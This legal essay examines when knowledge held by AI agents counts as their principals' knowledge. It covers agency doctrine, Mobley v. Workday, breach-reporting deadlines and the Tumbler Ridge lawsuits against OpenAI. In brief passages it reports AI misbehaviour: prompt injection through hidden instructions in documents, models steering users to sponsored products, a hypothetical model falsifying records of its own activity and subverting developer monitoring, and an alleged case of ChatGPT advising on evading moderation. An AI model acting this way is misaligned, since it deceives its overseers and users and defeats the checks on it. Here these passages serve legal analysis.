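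Suppose Isabella's company can search Henry's files for liens in 10 minutes, and the reference time is 60 minutes. The three error rates are 5%, 10% and 2%. The probability that all three stages go right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.838, so the total error is about 16%. The time factor is 1/(1 + 10/60), or about 0.857. Multiplying 0.857 by 0.838 gives a score of about 0.72. The company knows about the lien if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.8.

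The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has settled. The same search would score 0.83 with a reference time of 24 hours and 0.56 with a reference time of 20 minutes. Perrier leaves the basis for the thresholds to future research on regulators' guidance and enforcement. The formula also lets speed make up for error. An instant search that is wrong 28% of the time scores about the same as one that is never wrong but takes 23.5 minutes, though a court would surely prefer the slower search.

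For use in court, Perrier would replace each measured error rate with a cautious upper limit. If the company had tested each stage on 1,000 cases, one standard formula would add about 3.9 percentage points to each rate at 95% confidence. The score would fall to about 0.63, and with a threshold of 0.7 the company would no longer count as knowing about the lien. Less testing would lower the score further. Perrier partly offsets this by treating the use of a high-stakes system without any validation as evidence of recklessness.

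A more basic objection is that the score measures a company's ability to find out. The score is the same whether or not anyone at Isabella's company runs the search, and whatever the search finds. Perrier gives the example of a medical device maker whose monitoring is meant to confirm a failure rate below 0.05%. He writes that when the monitoring returns 0.1%, the claim that the device is safe has a low score. But the formula contains only time and error rates, which don't depend on the result. By itself, the formula would imply that the company knows both that the device is safe and that it is not.

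Perrier's best reply is that he considers what the company did as well as the score. The company has actual knowledge only if it ran the search. If a good search was available and nobody ran it, the company has only constructive knowledge, like an employer that never audited its hiring software for bias even though such audits are cheap and standard. If a manager tells staff not to run a quick and reliable check on transactions that a regulator has warned about, that is evidence of wilful blindness.

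On this reading, the score usefully measures how hard it is to excuse a company's ignorance. Clark's example also supports Perrier, because when looking takes almost no time, people hardly distinguish between knowing a fact and being able to find it. But the man with the phone looks because someone has asked him the time. A company could easily check millions of facts, but nothing prompts it to check most of them. Perrier deals with this by scoring only "legally relevant" facts, so a court must still use other law to decide which facts the company should have looked for.

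### What the agent has forgotten

A human agent may forget a fact they once knew. New York's highest court considered such a case in 1889. In February 1883, an attorney acting for Samuel Constant took a mortgage to secure a $6,000 loan but did not record it. Eleven months later, the same attorney took a mortgage on the same land for the University of Rochester. If his knowledge of the earlier mortgage counted as the university's, Constant's estate would be paid first.

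In *Constant v. University of Rochester*, Peckham wrote for the majority that the attorney must have had the fact "present to his mind at the very time of the transaction", and that the estate had to prove this clearly, which it could not do. The attorney had handled about three million dollars of similar business for Constant. The mortgage was in his office, but in a pigeonhole for mortgages that borrowers had paid off. A statement from the office mentioned it, but he would normally have seen that only the day after the closing. The university would not have been bound even if he had remembered the mortgage, as long as he honestly believed the borrower had repaid it.

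The pigeonhole resembles a database that nobody has searched, and the statement resembles a report that nobody has read. Peckham treated neither as knowledge, which supports a narrow view of what an AI agent knows from its files. His remark about honest mistakes is less appealing, because it would protect Isabella if her agent misread Maisie's letter as saying that Henry had paid off the debt. It also fits poorly with the modern rule, which covers what an agent has reason to know as well as what it knows.

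DeMott accepts that a principal is not deemed to know what the agent has forgotten, but she prefers cases that presume an agent still knows what he learned recently, because forgetting bad facts can be attractive once their consequences become clear. Lord Eldon, an English judge whom Peckham cites, was unwilling to hold that an attorney who had notice of a fact in the morning had forgotten it by the evening.

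If an AI agent's operator clears its context at noon, the agent no longer has the letter it read at nine, and the system's logs may prove this if somebody kept them. A presumption that people remember recent events is of little use against such proof. The software also forgets because someone configured it to, whereas Constant's attorney forgot because he was busy. Applied literally, Peckham's rule would let a principal avoid knowledge by configuring its agent to forget quickly.

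Peckham quotes the Lord Chancellor of Ireland, Lord Plunket, who said in 1838 that knowledge an agent acquires in the same transaction necessarily binds the principal. Whether the agent still had the knowledge in mind mattered only if it came from another transaction. Constant's attorney had learned of the first mortgage in separate business for a different client. So if Isabella's agent reads the letter on Monday while buying Henry's land for her, and its software deletes the letter before Friday's closing, the forgetting rule should not help her. DeMott's reasoning supports the same conclusion. Bernard had no duty to remember things for Isabella before she hired him, but an agent already working for her has a duty to report what matters.

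An operator might try to avoid this by dividing the purchase into many small tasks and clearing the memory after each one. A court could treat the tasks as parts of one transaction. Peckham also describes *Holden v. New York and Erie Bank*, which held that where an agency is continuous and consists of a long series of similar transactions, knowledge gained in one counts in the others. That holding could apply to an AI agent that buys land every week, but it is weaker authority where the agent's memory has been erased, because nobody in *Holden* disputed that the agent still knew the facts.

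### What the agent learned elsewhere

American and English courts differ on whether a principal is deemed to know facts that its agent learns outside the job. In *Société Générale v. Tramways Union*, an 1884 English case that DeMott describes, a company's secretary went to a relative's funeral, and at a family gathering that day a solicitor read out an agreement that gave someone a claim over shares in the company. The court held that the company did not have notice of the claim, because the secretary was not representing it at the funeral.

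Most American courts would ask only whether the fact was material to the secretary's duties, unless he had learned it in confidence. The second Restatement explained that an agent's mind "cannot be divided into compartments". DeMott adds that principals often choose agents for knowledge the agents gained elsewhere. She also doubts that a modern English court would go as far as the 1884 court did, for instance if the company had assured a lender that it knew of no claims on its shares.

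Software can keep separate memories for separate tasks. Suppose Isabella uses one AI assistant for both her family correspondence and her museum company's purchases, and a cousin's email mentions Maisie's lien. If the assistant carries its memory from one task to the other, the American approach treats the company as knowing about the lien, and the English approach of 1884 probably does not. If she gives the two tasks separate memories, both approaches lead to the same result. The assistant buying the land has no access to the email, so it has no knowledge of the lien to impute to the company, unless a court may combine what separate agents hold.

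There are sometimes good reasons to keep information separate. The law already recognizes a lawyer's duty to keep one client's confidences from another, and Chopra notes that barriers such as medical privacy rules can limit what a company counts as knowing. A company that runs one assistant for patients' records and another for sales should not be penalized for keeping them apart.

Other divisions may serve only to keep the principal ignorant. Perrier describes a company that moves highly relevant documents into a store that its company-wide search leaves out, and he calls this wilful blindness. But he adopts the U.S. Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, which requires a person to believe that the particular fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Isabella would not meet the first requirement if she had separated the memories on the day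 she installed the software, before anyone mentioned Henry's land. The same-transaction rule would not apply to her either, because the assistant read her cousin's email while working on a different matter. Maisie would have to persuade a court that choosing such a design is itself a reason to treat Isabella as knowing about the lien, and neither *Constant* nor *Société Générale* supports that.

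## Whose knowledge is it: the developer's, the deployer's or the user's?

Isabella's assistant worked only for her and her company. Commercial AI agents often have more parties behind them. Take an AI agent that buys parts for manufacturers. A developer trained the underlying model, and a host runs it on its servers. A third company, the deployer, built the model into a purchasing service and wrote the agent's standing instructions. The users are the deployer's customers, who tell the agent what to buy.

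Customer A makes electric bicycles. While buying for A, the agent opens a report from A's test laboratory, which found that one supplier's battery packs can catch fire if charged in the cold. Three weeks later customer B, which makes mobility scooters, asks for battery packs, and the agent buys the same ones. A scooter catches fire and injures its rider. Nobody who works for B had heard of the defect. The rider wants punitive damages from B, which may depend on whether B knew of it. B wants to sue the supplier for hiding the defect, and the supplier may answer that B knew through its agent.

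### Finding the principal and the agent

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this division of labour defeats the analogy with agency. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but here the trainer sets the model's weights, the host sets the rules for serving it, the deployer builds the software around it and the user writes the request. Control is part of the definition of agency, but it is spread over layers that the user can neither see nor change. Outsiders, who might bribe or persuade a human agent, can redirect an AI agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads.

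This is less of an obstacle for questions of knowledge than it looks. Cheong and colleagues accept that human agency often involves organisations and intermediaries, and that the law treats each link as a separate pair of principal and agent. A solicitor answers to an employer and a professional regulator as well as to the client, but the client is still the principal. By the same method, B is the natural principal for the purchase of the batteries, because the agent bought them on B's behalf and on B's orders, just as A was for the earlier purchase. The developer and the host had no interest in which batteries B bought.

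It is harder to say who B's legal agent is, because current American law does not allow software to be a legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper, considers several arrangements. If a passenger asks an airline's AI agent to book a flight, the airline is the principal and the passenger is the third party dealing with it. If a literary agency uses AI agents to pitch an author's manuscript to publishers, the agency, not the software, is the author's legal agent.

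The purchasing service resembles the literary agency, because the deployer has undertaken to deal with suppliers for B. To find that B knew of the laboratory report, a court must first decide that the deployer knows what its software read, which is easy if an employee also read the report but otherwise requires extending existing law. The second step, from the deployer to B, is ordinary imputation between two companies. If B had licensed the software and run it in-house, there would be no legal agent in between, and B's knowledge would depend entirely on that extension. If the supplier had offered the purchasing agent on its own website, whatever the agent knew would count, if at all, against the supplier.

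Divided control does more damage to the reasons for imputation. DeMott's justification depends on the principal's control over the agent's incentives. Suppose the deployer's standing instructions, which B never sees, favour suppliers that pay it a commission. This is plausible, since Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. B did not create that incentive and could not easily discover it, so charging B with the agent's knowledge puts pressure on the wrong company. The remaining reason for imputation is Dalley's argument that B chose to buy through this service and should take the consequences.

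### Subagents

Now suppose B hires a procurement consultancy, which uses the deployer's service to fill the order. The consultancy is B's agent, and the deployer is a subagent, meaning someone an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for a principal. If each link is an agency relationship, the deployer's knowledge of a fact counts as the consultancy's, and the consultancy's as B's, as long as the fact is material to the duties at each link. A fire risk is material to both, so the deployer's knowledge of it would count as B's despite the intermediary.

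*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the software cannot fit into this chain as the deployer's subagent under section 3.15 of the third Restatement. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal, but software has nothing to pay with. A subagent must also put the principal's interests ahead of those of the agent who appointed it, whereas developers' instructions override users' instructions for safety reasons. The second reason is weaker, since a human subagent may also refuse an unlawful order, but the first is enough. The paper concludes that the company providing the service must be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

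The developer and the host are probably not subagents either. They supply a model and computing power, and have not agreed to buy batteries for anyone. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026) gives a clear case from hiring, in which a publisher that releases a model's weights is not the agent of an employer that downloads and runs the model, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. A developer that sells access to its model has a continuing contract with the deployer, but only to supply a model. So if the developer's tests have shown that the model often overlooks safety notices, agency law does not charge B with knowing that.

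### Two customers and a secret

The deployer works for both A and B. A person can be the agent of two principals, as the attorney was in *Constant v. University of Rochester*. The defect is plainly material to the deployer's duties to B. Under the modern American rule, B is therefore deemed to know what the deployer learned while working for A, unless an exception applies.

The likely exception is confidentiality. Section 8.05 of the Restatement, as Cheong and colleagues summarize it, forbids an agent to disclose or repurpose a principal's information without authorization. The laboratory report belongs to A, which may not want its competitors to benefit from its testing. If the deployer owes A a duty not to tell B, the law does not impute the knowledge to B. The rider then loses the argument for punitive damages, and B keeps its claim against the supplier. If the agent had instead learned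 of the defect from a public recall notice while shopping for A, the information would not be confidential, and the law would impute the knowledge to B.

B cannot create this exception by telling the deployer to withhold bad news, because the deployer must owe the duty of silence to someone else. The deployer's contract with A can create or remove the exception. Some services may reserve the right to use what they learn from one customer to improve what they do for others. If A has agreed to such a term and it covers the laboratory report, the deployer is free to warn B and can hardly plead confidentiality.

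Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) would make that kind of sharing harder. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, they propose that developers and deployers use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use. They point out that a lawyer who uses one client's information to benefit another breaches the duty of loyalty even if the first client loses nothing, and they would apply the same rule to the operator of a shopping agent that gathers competitive intelligence from its users' purchases.

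Under that rule, the deployer could not even quietly steer B towards another supplier. But section 8.11 requires an agent to tell its principal material facts, so the deployer's duties to A and B conflict. A careful human agent would ask A for permission or turn down B's order. An AI service can avoid the conflict by giving each customer a separate memory. B would then be deemed to know what A's memory contains only if a court combined the two memories.

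One objection is that every deployer could put a confidentiality clause in every contract, so that no customer would ever be deemed to know what the agent had learned for another. Law firms are in roughly this position, and it is tolerable for the same reason: without confidentiality, A would not let the agent read its laboratory reports. The rider is worse off as a result, though product liability claims generally do not require proof that the manufacturer knew of the defect.

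### *Mobley v. Workday*

A large American discrimination case raises the question of whether companies that supply AI services are their customers' agents. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers. The federal discrimination statutes he relied on cover employers and "any agent" of an employer.

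In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Judge Rita Lin asked what function the employers had delegated. Mobley alleged that they had handed over the traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, and it made no difference that software did it. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Neither is the provider of the email service that carries the rejections. The order does not conflict with the Restatement's position on software, because the agent in this theory is Workday the company.

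By the same reasoning the deployer looks like B's agent, since B has delegated the choice of supplier. But Judge Lin was applying statutes that make agents themselves liable, and she did not decide whether an agent's knowledge counts against the employer. At the hearing she had asked about a vendor that knowingly supplies a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the employers using it don't know that it does so. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Judge Lin observed that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable, and her solution was to hold the vendor responsible for its own conduct.

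Another solution is to impute the vendor's knowledge to the employers. The order does not discuss this, and it might not be enough. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because being aware that a tool has discriminatory effects is not the same as intending them.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that developers and deployers would owe users a duty of loyalty under the common law, because agency requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. They treat agency law as a template for legislation. Chang defends the *Mobley* theory by quoting the Restatement's comments, under which a principal keeps its right of control even if it never exercises it, and a person can be an agent even if the principal cannot direct their professional judgment. Employers can reconfigure Workday's features, audit the results, overrule them or end the contract.

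Chang's reading fits the Restatement better, although the power to end a contract is weak evidence of agency, since an employer can also leave its email provider. Under the Restatement, a principal can also give interim instructions once the work has begun. B can do this by telling the purchasing agent halfway through an order to avoid a particular supplier. This arguably makes the deployer a clearer case of an agent than Workday.

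No court has yet found that Workday was anyone's agent. The 2024 order held only that Mobley's allegations were plausible. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July the court refused Workday an early appeal, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

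Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the wider discrimination claims. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge agency job by job. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

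### What does the developer know?

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on the deployer's own systems and the developer cannot read its logs. The developer then knows nothing about the batteries. None of its staff has seen A's report, it has no access to the report, and the agent was not buying on its behalf, so there is no basis for imputing knowledge to the developer.

A contract can have much the same effect as a technical barrier. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused, in *Mobley*, to make Workday hand over its customers' data on job applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that a party must produce documents under its control, and that Workday had no legal right to obtain this data on demand, although its contract let it produce the data under a court order. CDF Labor Law (2026) traces the ruling to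 a clause giving customers ownership of their content. The ruling is about evidence, but its reasoning applies fairly well to knowledge. If a developer could open a customer's logs but has promised not to, it does not have ready access to their contents.

If the developer may read the logs but never does, it lacks actual knowledge of the defect. It has constructive knowledge only if it had a duty to look, for example because it had promised the deployer to monitor the agent for safety problems. It would then be liable for breaking its own promise. An unopened alert from its monitoring software headed "battery fire risk" would give it reason to know. If the developer also sells the purchasing service, it is the deployer as well, and what it knows may count against its customers.

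Developers are more likely to know how their systems tend to behave than what any one copy has found, and their knowledge of that behavior can be hard to prove. Workday uses its own hiring tools, so Judge Beeler found its workforce filings to federal agencies relevant to what it knew about possible disparities and ordered it to produce them. But she let it withhold its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. If those tests revealed a bias, Workday knows about it, but the applicants will have to prove that with other evidence.

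## When an AI system detects a danger, does its principal's duty to act begin?

The question for the scooter maker was whether it knew of the battery defect before it placed its order, but in many other cases the exact hour matters. Many duties begin when an organisation "discovers" something or "becomes aware" of it, and some allow only a day to act. AI agents work through nights and weekends, so if whatever an agent records immediately counts as its principal's knowledge, a deadline can pass before any person has heard of the problem.

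Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to watch its computer network. At 02:00 on Saturday 7 November 2026, the agent notices someone using a stolen password to copy patients' files. It blocks the password and records the breach accurately in its log. The hospital's security team does not work at weekends, so an analyst does not read the log until 09:00 on Monday.

### Five deadlines and a weekend

The American health-privacy rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), requires a hospital to notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovering a breach. The hospital counts as knowing of the breach if any member of its workforce, or any agent, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The knowledge of the person who committed the breach doesn't count,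 since that person is unlikely to report it. The rule goes further than ordinary imputation, which, on DeMott's account, excludes facts that an agent should have known but didn't.

The AI agent's own knowledge probably does not start the 60 days. The rule refers to a "person" who is a workforce member or agent, and it leaves the meaning of "agent" to the federal common law of agency, where courts often follow the Restatement. But the reasonable-diligence clause may still start the period on the day the AI detected the breach. A hospital that installs a round-the-clock monitor with no way to alert off-duty staff will struggle to argue that a diligent security team would not have learned of the breach until Monday. The hospital must also prove that it gave notice as the rule requires, and the 02:00 entry in its own log would make that harder.

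An outside company might run the monitoring instead. If that company is the hospital's agent and one of its night staff reads the log on Saturday, the hospital's 60 days start on Saturday, even if the company doesn't tell the hospital until Monday.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is less explicit about whose knowledge counts. Under Article 33, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (the "controller") must notify the regulator within 72 hours of "having become aware" of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches.

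The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It allows a short investigation first. Anyone who read the agent's log would have that certainty, but the Board's guidance does not settle whether an organisation can be certain of something that none of its staff has read. The Board does expect controllers to be able to detect breaches promptly, so a regulator would be unlikely to excuse leaving an alert unread for two days. If the 72 hours began on Saturday, the hospital has 17 hours left when the analyst opens the log. It can still report late if it gives reasons for the delay.

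The Board's rule on outside companies differs from the American one. When an outside company processes data for a controller, the Board treats the controller as aware of a breach once the company has told the controller about it. The time limit would therefore not start when the night worker reads the log on Saturday.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and other products with digital elements. The hospital has no reporting duty under it, but the maker of the hospital's record-keeping software might. Suppose the intruder got in through a flaw in that software, and the maker's AI agent logged the attack at 02:00. Article 14, which has applied since 11 September 2026, requires the maker to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If the maker became aware when its agent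 did, the first deadline passed at 02:00 on Sunday, 31 hours before anyone read the log. The Act does not define awareness, but it defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it, which at least excludes vague alerts.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents that a high-risk AI system has led to, such as a death or an infringement of fundamental rights. The Saturday breach would qualify only if a high-risk system, perhaps the hospital's triage software, had caused it. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*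 lists shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The words about the deployer could mean that the hospital's awareness starts the software company's reporting period. They could also apply only when the deployer has to make the report itself. On the first reading, Article 73 imputes the hospital's knowledge to the software company, even though the two may have no agency relationship.

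Article 73 is formally in force, but it may bind few people, if any, before the end of 2027. In 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose text on EUR-Lex postpones most of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Article 73 is in another part of the Act and kept its original date, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed provisions include almost all of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, as the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

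California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. CalMatters (2025) gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), xAI and OpenAI were the only developers publicly known to be covered that month. Under the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

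Theft of patients' files would not qualify as a critical safety incident under California's frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident: interference with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a fourth, which does not require anyone to be hurt, in which a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

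For SB 53, the log has to contain something else, such as a record that an unreleased model has been falsifying records of its own activity. An engineer who reads this on Monday must still work out how dangerous it is. The 24-hour limit depends on discovering both the incident and the danger, so it probably starts on Monday at the earliest, unless the monitoring agent had also assessed the danger.

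The table shows the deadline for each report if the clock starts with the log entry and if it starts with the analyst. The deadlines don't include weekend extensions, and they are based on facts adjusted to fit each law.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Counting from the log entry | Counting from the analyst's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-privacy rule | Discovery, or when reasonable diligence would have led to it | 60 days | 6 January 2027 | 8 January 2027 |
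| GDPR, Article 33 | Becoming aware | 72 hours | Tuesday 10 November, 02:00 | Thursday 12 November, 09:00 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Becoming aware | 24 hours (early warning) | Sunday 8 November, 02:00 | Tuesday 10 November, 09:00 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Becoming aware | 15 days | 22 November | 24 November |
| SB 53, ordinary report | Discovering the incident | 15 days | 22 November | 24 November |
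| SB 53, imminent danger | Discovering the danger | 24 hours | Sunday 8 November, 02:00 | Tuesday 10 November, 09:00 |

A weekend's delay hardly matters under a 60-day rule, but a 24-hour deadline can expire before anyone reads the alert. A legislator who wants the deadline to run from machine detection therefore has to allow enough time for a person to read the alert, or require the organisation to have someone on duty at all hours to read it.

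### What an alert is worth

The hospital's agent had watched the files being copied, and its log was right. Many detection systems produce something much closer to a guess. Suppose a chatbot company screens a million conversations, 20 of which contain a real threat of violence. Its software catches 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations:

real threats flagged = 20 × 0.95 = 19

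harmless conversations flagged = 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are real = 19 / 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

A flag raises the probability of a real threat from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 54, so about 98% of flags are false. On these figures, a flag alone does not give the company actual knowledge of a threat. It probably does not give the company reason to know of one either, because a reasonable person would not infer a threat from evidence that is usually wrong. Ignoring a single flag would not be wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*, because the threat is not highly probable. The closest match is the weakest grade in *Baden*, knowledge that calls for further inquiry.

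The inquiry is practical here, since a team spending five minutes on each conversation could read all 1,019 in about 85 hours. If the reviewers recognised 90% of the real threats and wrongly confirmed 2% of the false alarms, they would pass on about 17 real threats and 20 harmless conversations. More than half of the cases left after human review would therefore still be false alarms.

The company may still have a duty to act on those 37 cases, even if it doesn't know that any particular user is going to hurt someone. It does know that each of them presents a serious risk, and a duty can arise from that risk. Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, a hosting company that becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The 37 cases would surely meet that standard. It is less certain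 whether a bare flag would, or whether a private chat with a chatbot counts as hosting.

The false-alarm argument also protects a principal less when its system is an AI agent rather than a simple classifier. A classifier only labels a message, while an agent can also read the rest of the user's conversations, compare dates and places, and write a report explaining its reasons. If that report would convince a competent reviewer, the principal can't argue that the alert was too uncertain to count, and can argue only that no person had read it.

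### What platforms know

Courts have considered what a company knows when its computers handle more material than its staff could read, mostly in copyright cases about video sites. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit dealt with thousands of clips that users had uploaded without permission. American law protects a host that has no actual knowledge of infringing material and is not aware of facts that make infringement apparent, as long as it promptly removes what it learns about. Viacom relied partly on surveys in which YouTube employees estimated that 75% to 80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material.

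The court held that such general knowledge was not enough. YouTube would lose its protection only if it knew of particular infringing clips, or knew facts that would have made a particular infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The court added that wilful blindness to particular infringements could count as knowledge of them.

The EU Court of Justice took a similar view in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). A host loses its protection only if it knows of specific illegal content, and it does not acquire that knowledge merely because its software indexes uploads, provides a search function and recommends videos. Using software to look for infringements does not remove the protection either. A complaint gives the host knowledge only if it contains enough information for the host to see, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal.

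By this reasoning, the chatbot company has only general knowledge, like that from YouTube's surveys, because it is nearly certain that about 19 of its 1,019 flags are real but doesn't know which 19. The European test for complaints could be adapted so that an alert counts as knowledge once it contains enough for a diligent reader to recognise the danger without much further work. The hospital's log would meet this test, unlike a bare label reading "violence". This seems a better test than asking whether a machine produced the alert, since a vague note from an employee would fail it too.

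The analogy has limits. Neither court had to decide whether a host knows about a clip that its software has correctly identified but nobody has reviewed. Both applied rules that legislatures wrote to protect hosts, partly because nobody could run a video site if it were liable for every upload. A hospital that overlooks a breach has no comparable protection. Both cases also concerned copyright, where a few days' delay costs money. The case for expecting a company to look at an alert is much stronger when the alert concerns a planned killing.

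### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a later complaint described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting.

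Police say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) recounts that she then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

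*OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reported that seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in California on 29 April. Thirty more plaintiffs, including survivors, sued on 2 September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued on 21 September. It wants damages to help cover costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

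The plaintiffs allege much more than OpenAI has admitted. They say that the company's investigators read the flagged conversations, concluded that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Leaders then allegedly overruled the investigators to protect the company's reputation. In the September complaints, the plaintiffs attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone reporting to him, with Altman's approval. They make this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they expect to prove but do not yet know first-hand.

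Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and denied that politics or public relations played any role. He said the investigators report to him. In his statement to NPR, Kwon disputed who made the decision and why, but not that people at OpenAI considered the account and chose not to refer it to the police.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It had filed dozens of motions making this argument by September, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). A further motion became public on 7 December, although IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) puts the filing some weeks earlier. In it, OpenAI argues that the law did not require it to report Van Rootselaar, accuses the plaintiffs of quoting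 her conversations selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

No court has yet decided what OpenAI's staff knew or whether the company had a duty to warn anyone. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's order of 3 December dealt only with whether to seal the quoted conversations. She refused to seal them entirely, but allowed redactions for weapons instructions and references to third parties. The order could still matter a good deal to the question of knowledge, because the conversations show what a reviewer could have seen.

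### Knowing and having to act

If employees read the conversations in June 2025, the ordinary rules of imputation are enough to show that OpenAI knew what was in them. It doesn't matter whether the employees told Altman the details, because assessing such conversations was their job. But they knew less than the complaints sometimes suggest. They knew that a user had described gun violence and, if the plaintiffs are right, thought the threat credible, but they could not have known that she would attack a particular school eight months later.

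Even complete knowledge would not settle whether a principal has a duty to act, because American tort law generally does not require people to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, even when they see it coming. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could readily identify, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or ought to recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

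In its motion, OpenAI denies that it has the same "special duty to warn" as a psychotherapist. This is a strong but limited point. A therapist has a professional relationship with a patient, while OpenAI's staff will never encounter most of its many users. *Tarasoff* also involved a victim the therapist could have identified, and nobody has yet shown that Van Rootselaar named her victims. The judge might not apply Californian law, because everyone who died was in British Columbia.

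The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack and of designing a dangerous product. These claims do not depend on treating OpenAI as a therapist. Bot Mutiny cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. The rule that protects bystanders does not protect people who helped to create the danger, so if ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack, OpenAI's argument about warnings would apply to only part of the claim. The 1,800 refusals are evidence that the system usually did not help, although a plaintiff needs to prove only the occasions when it did.

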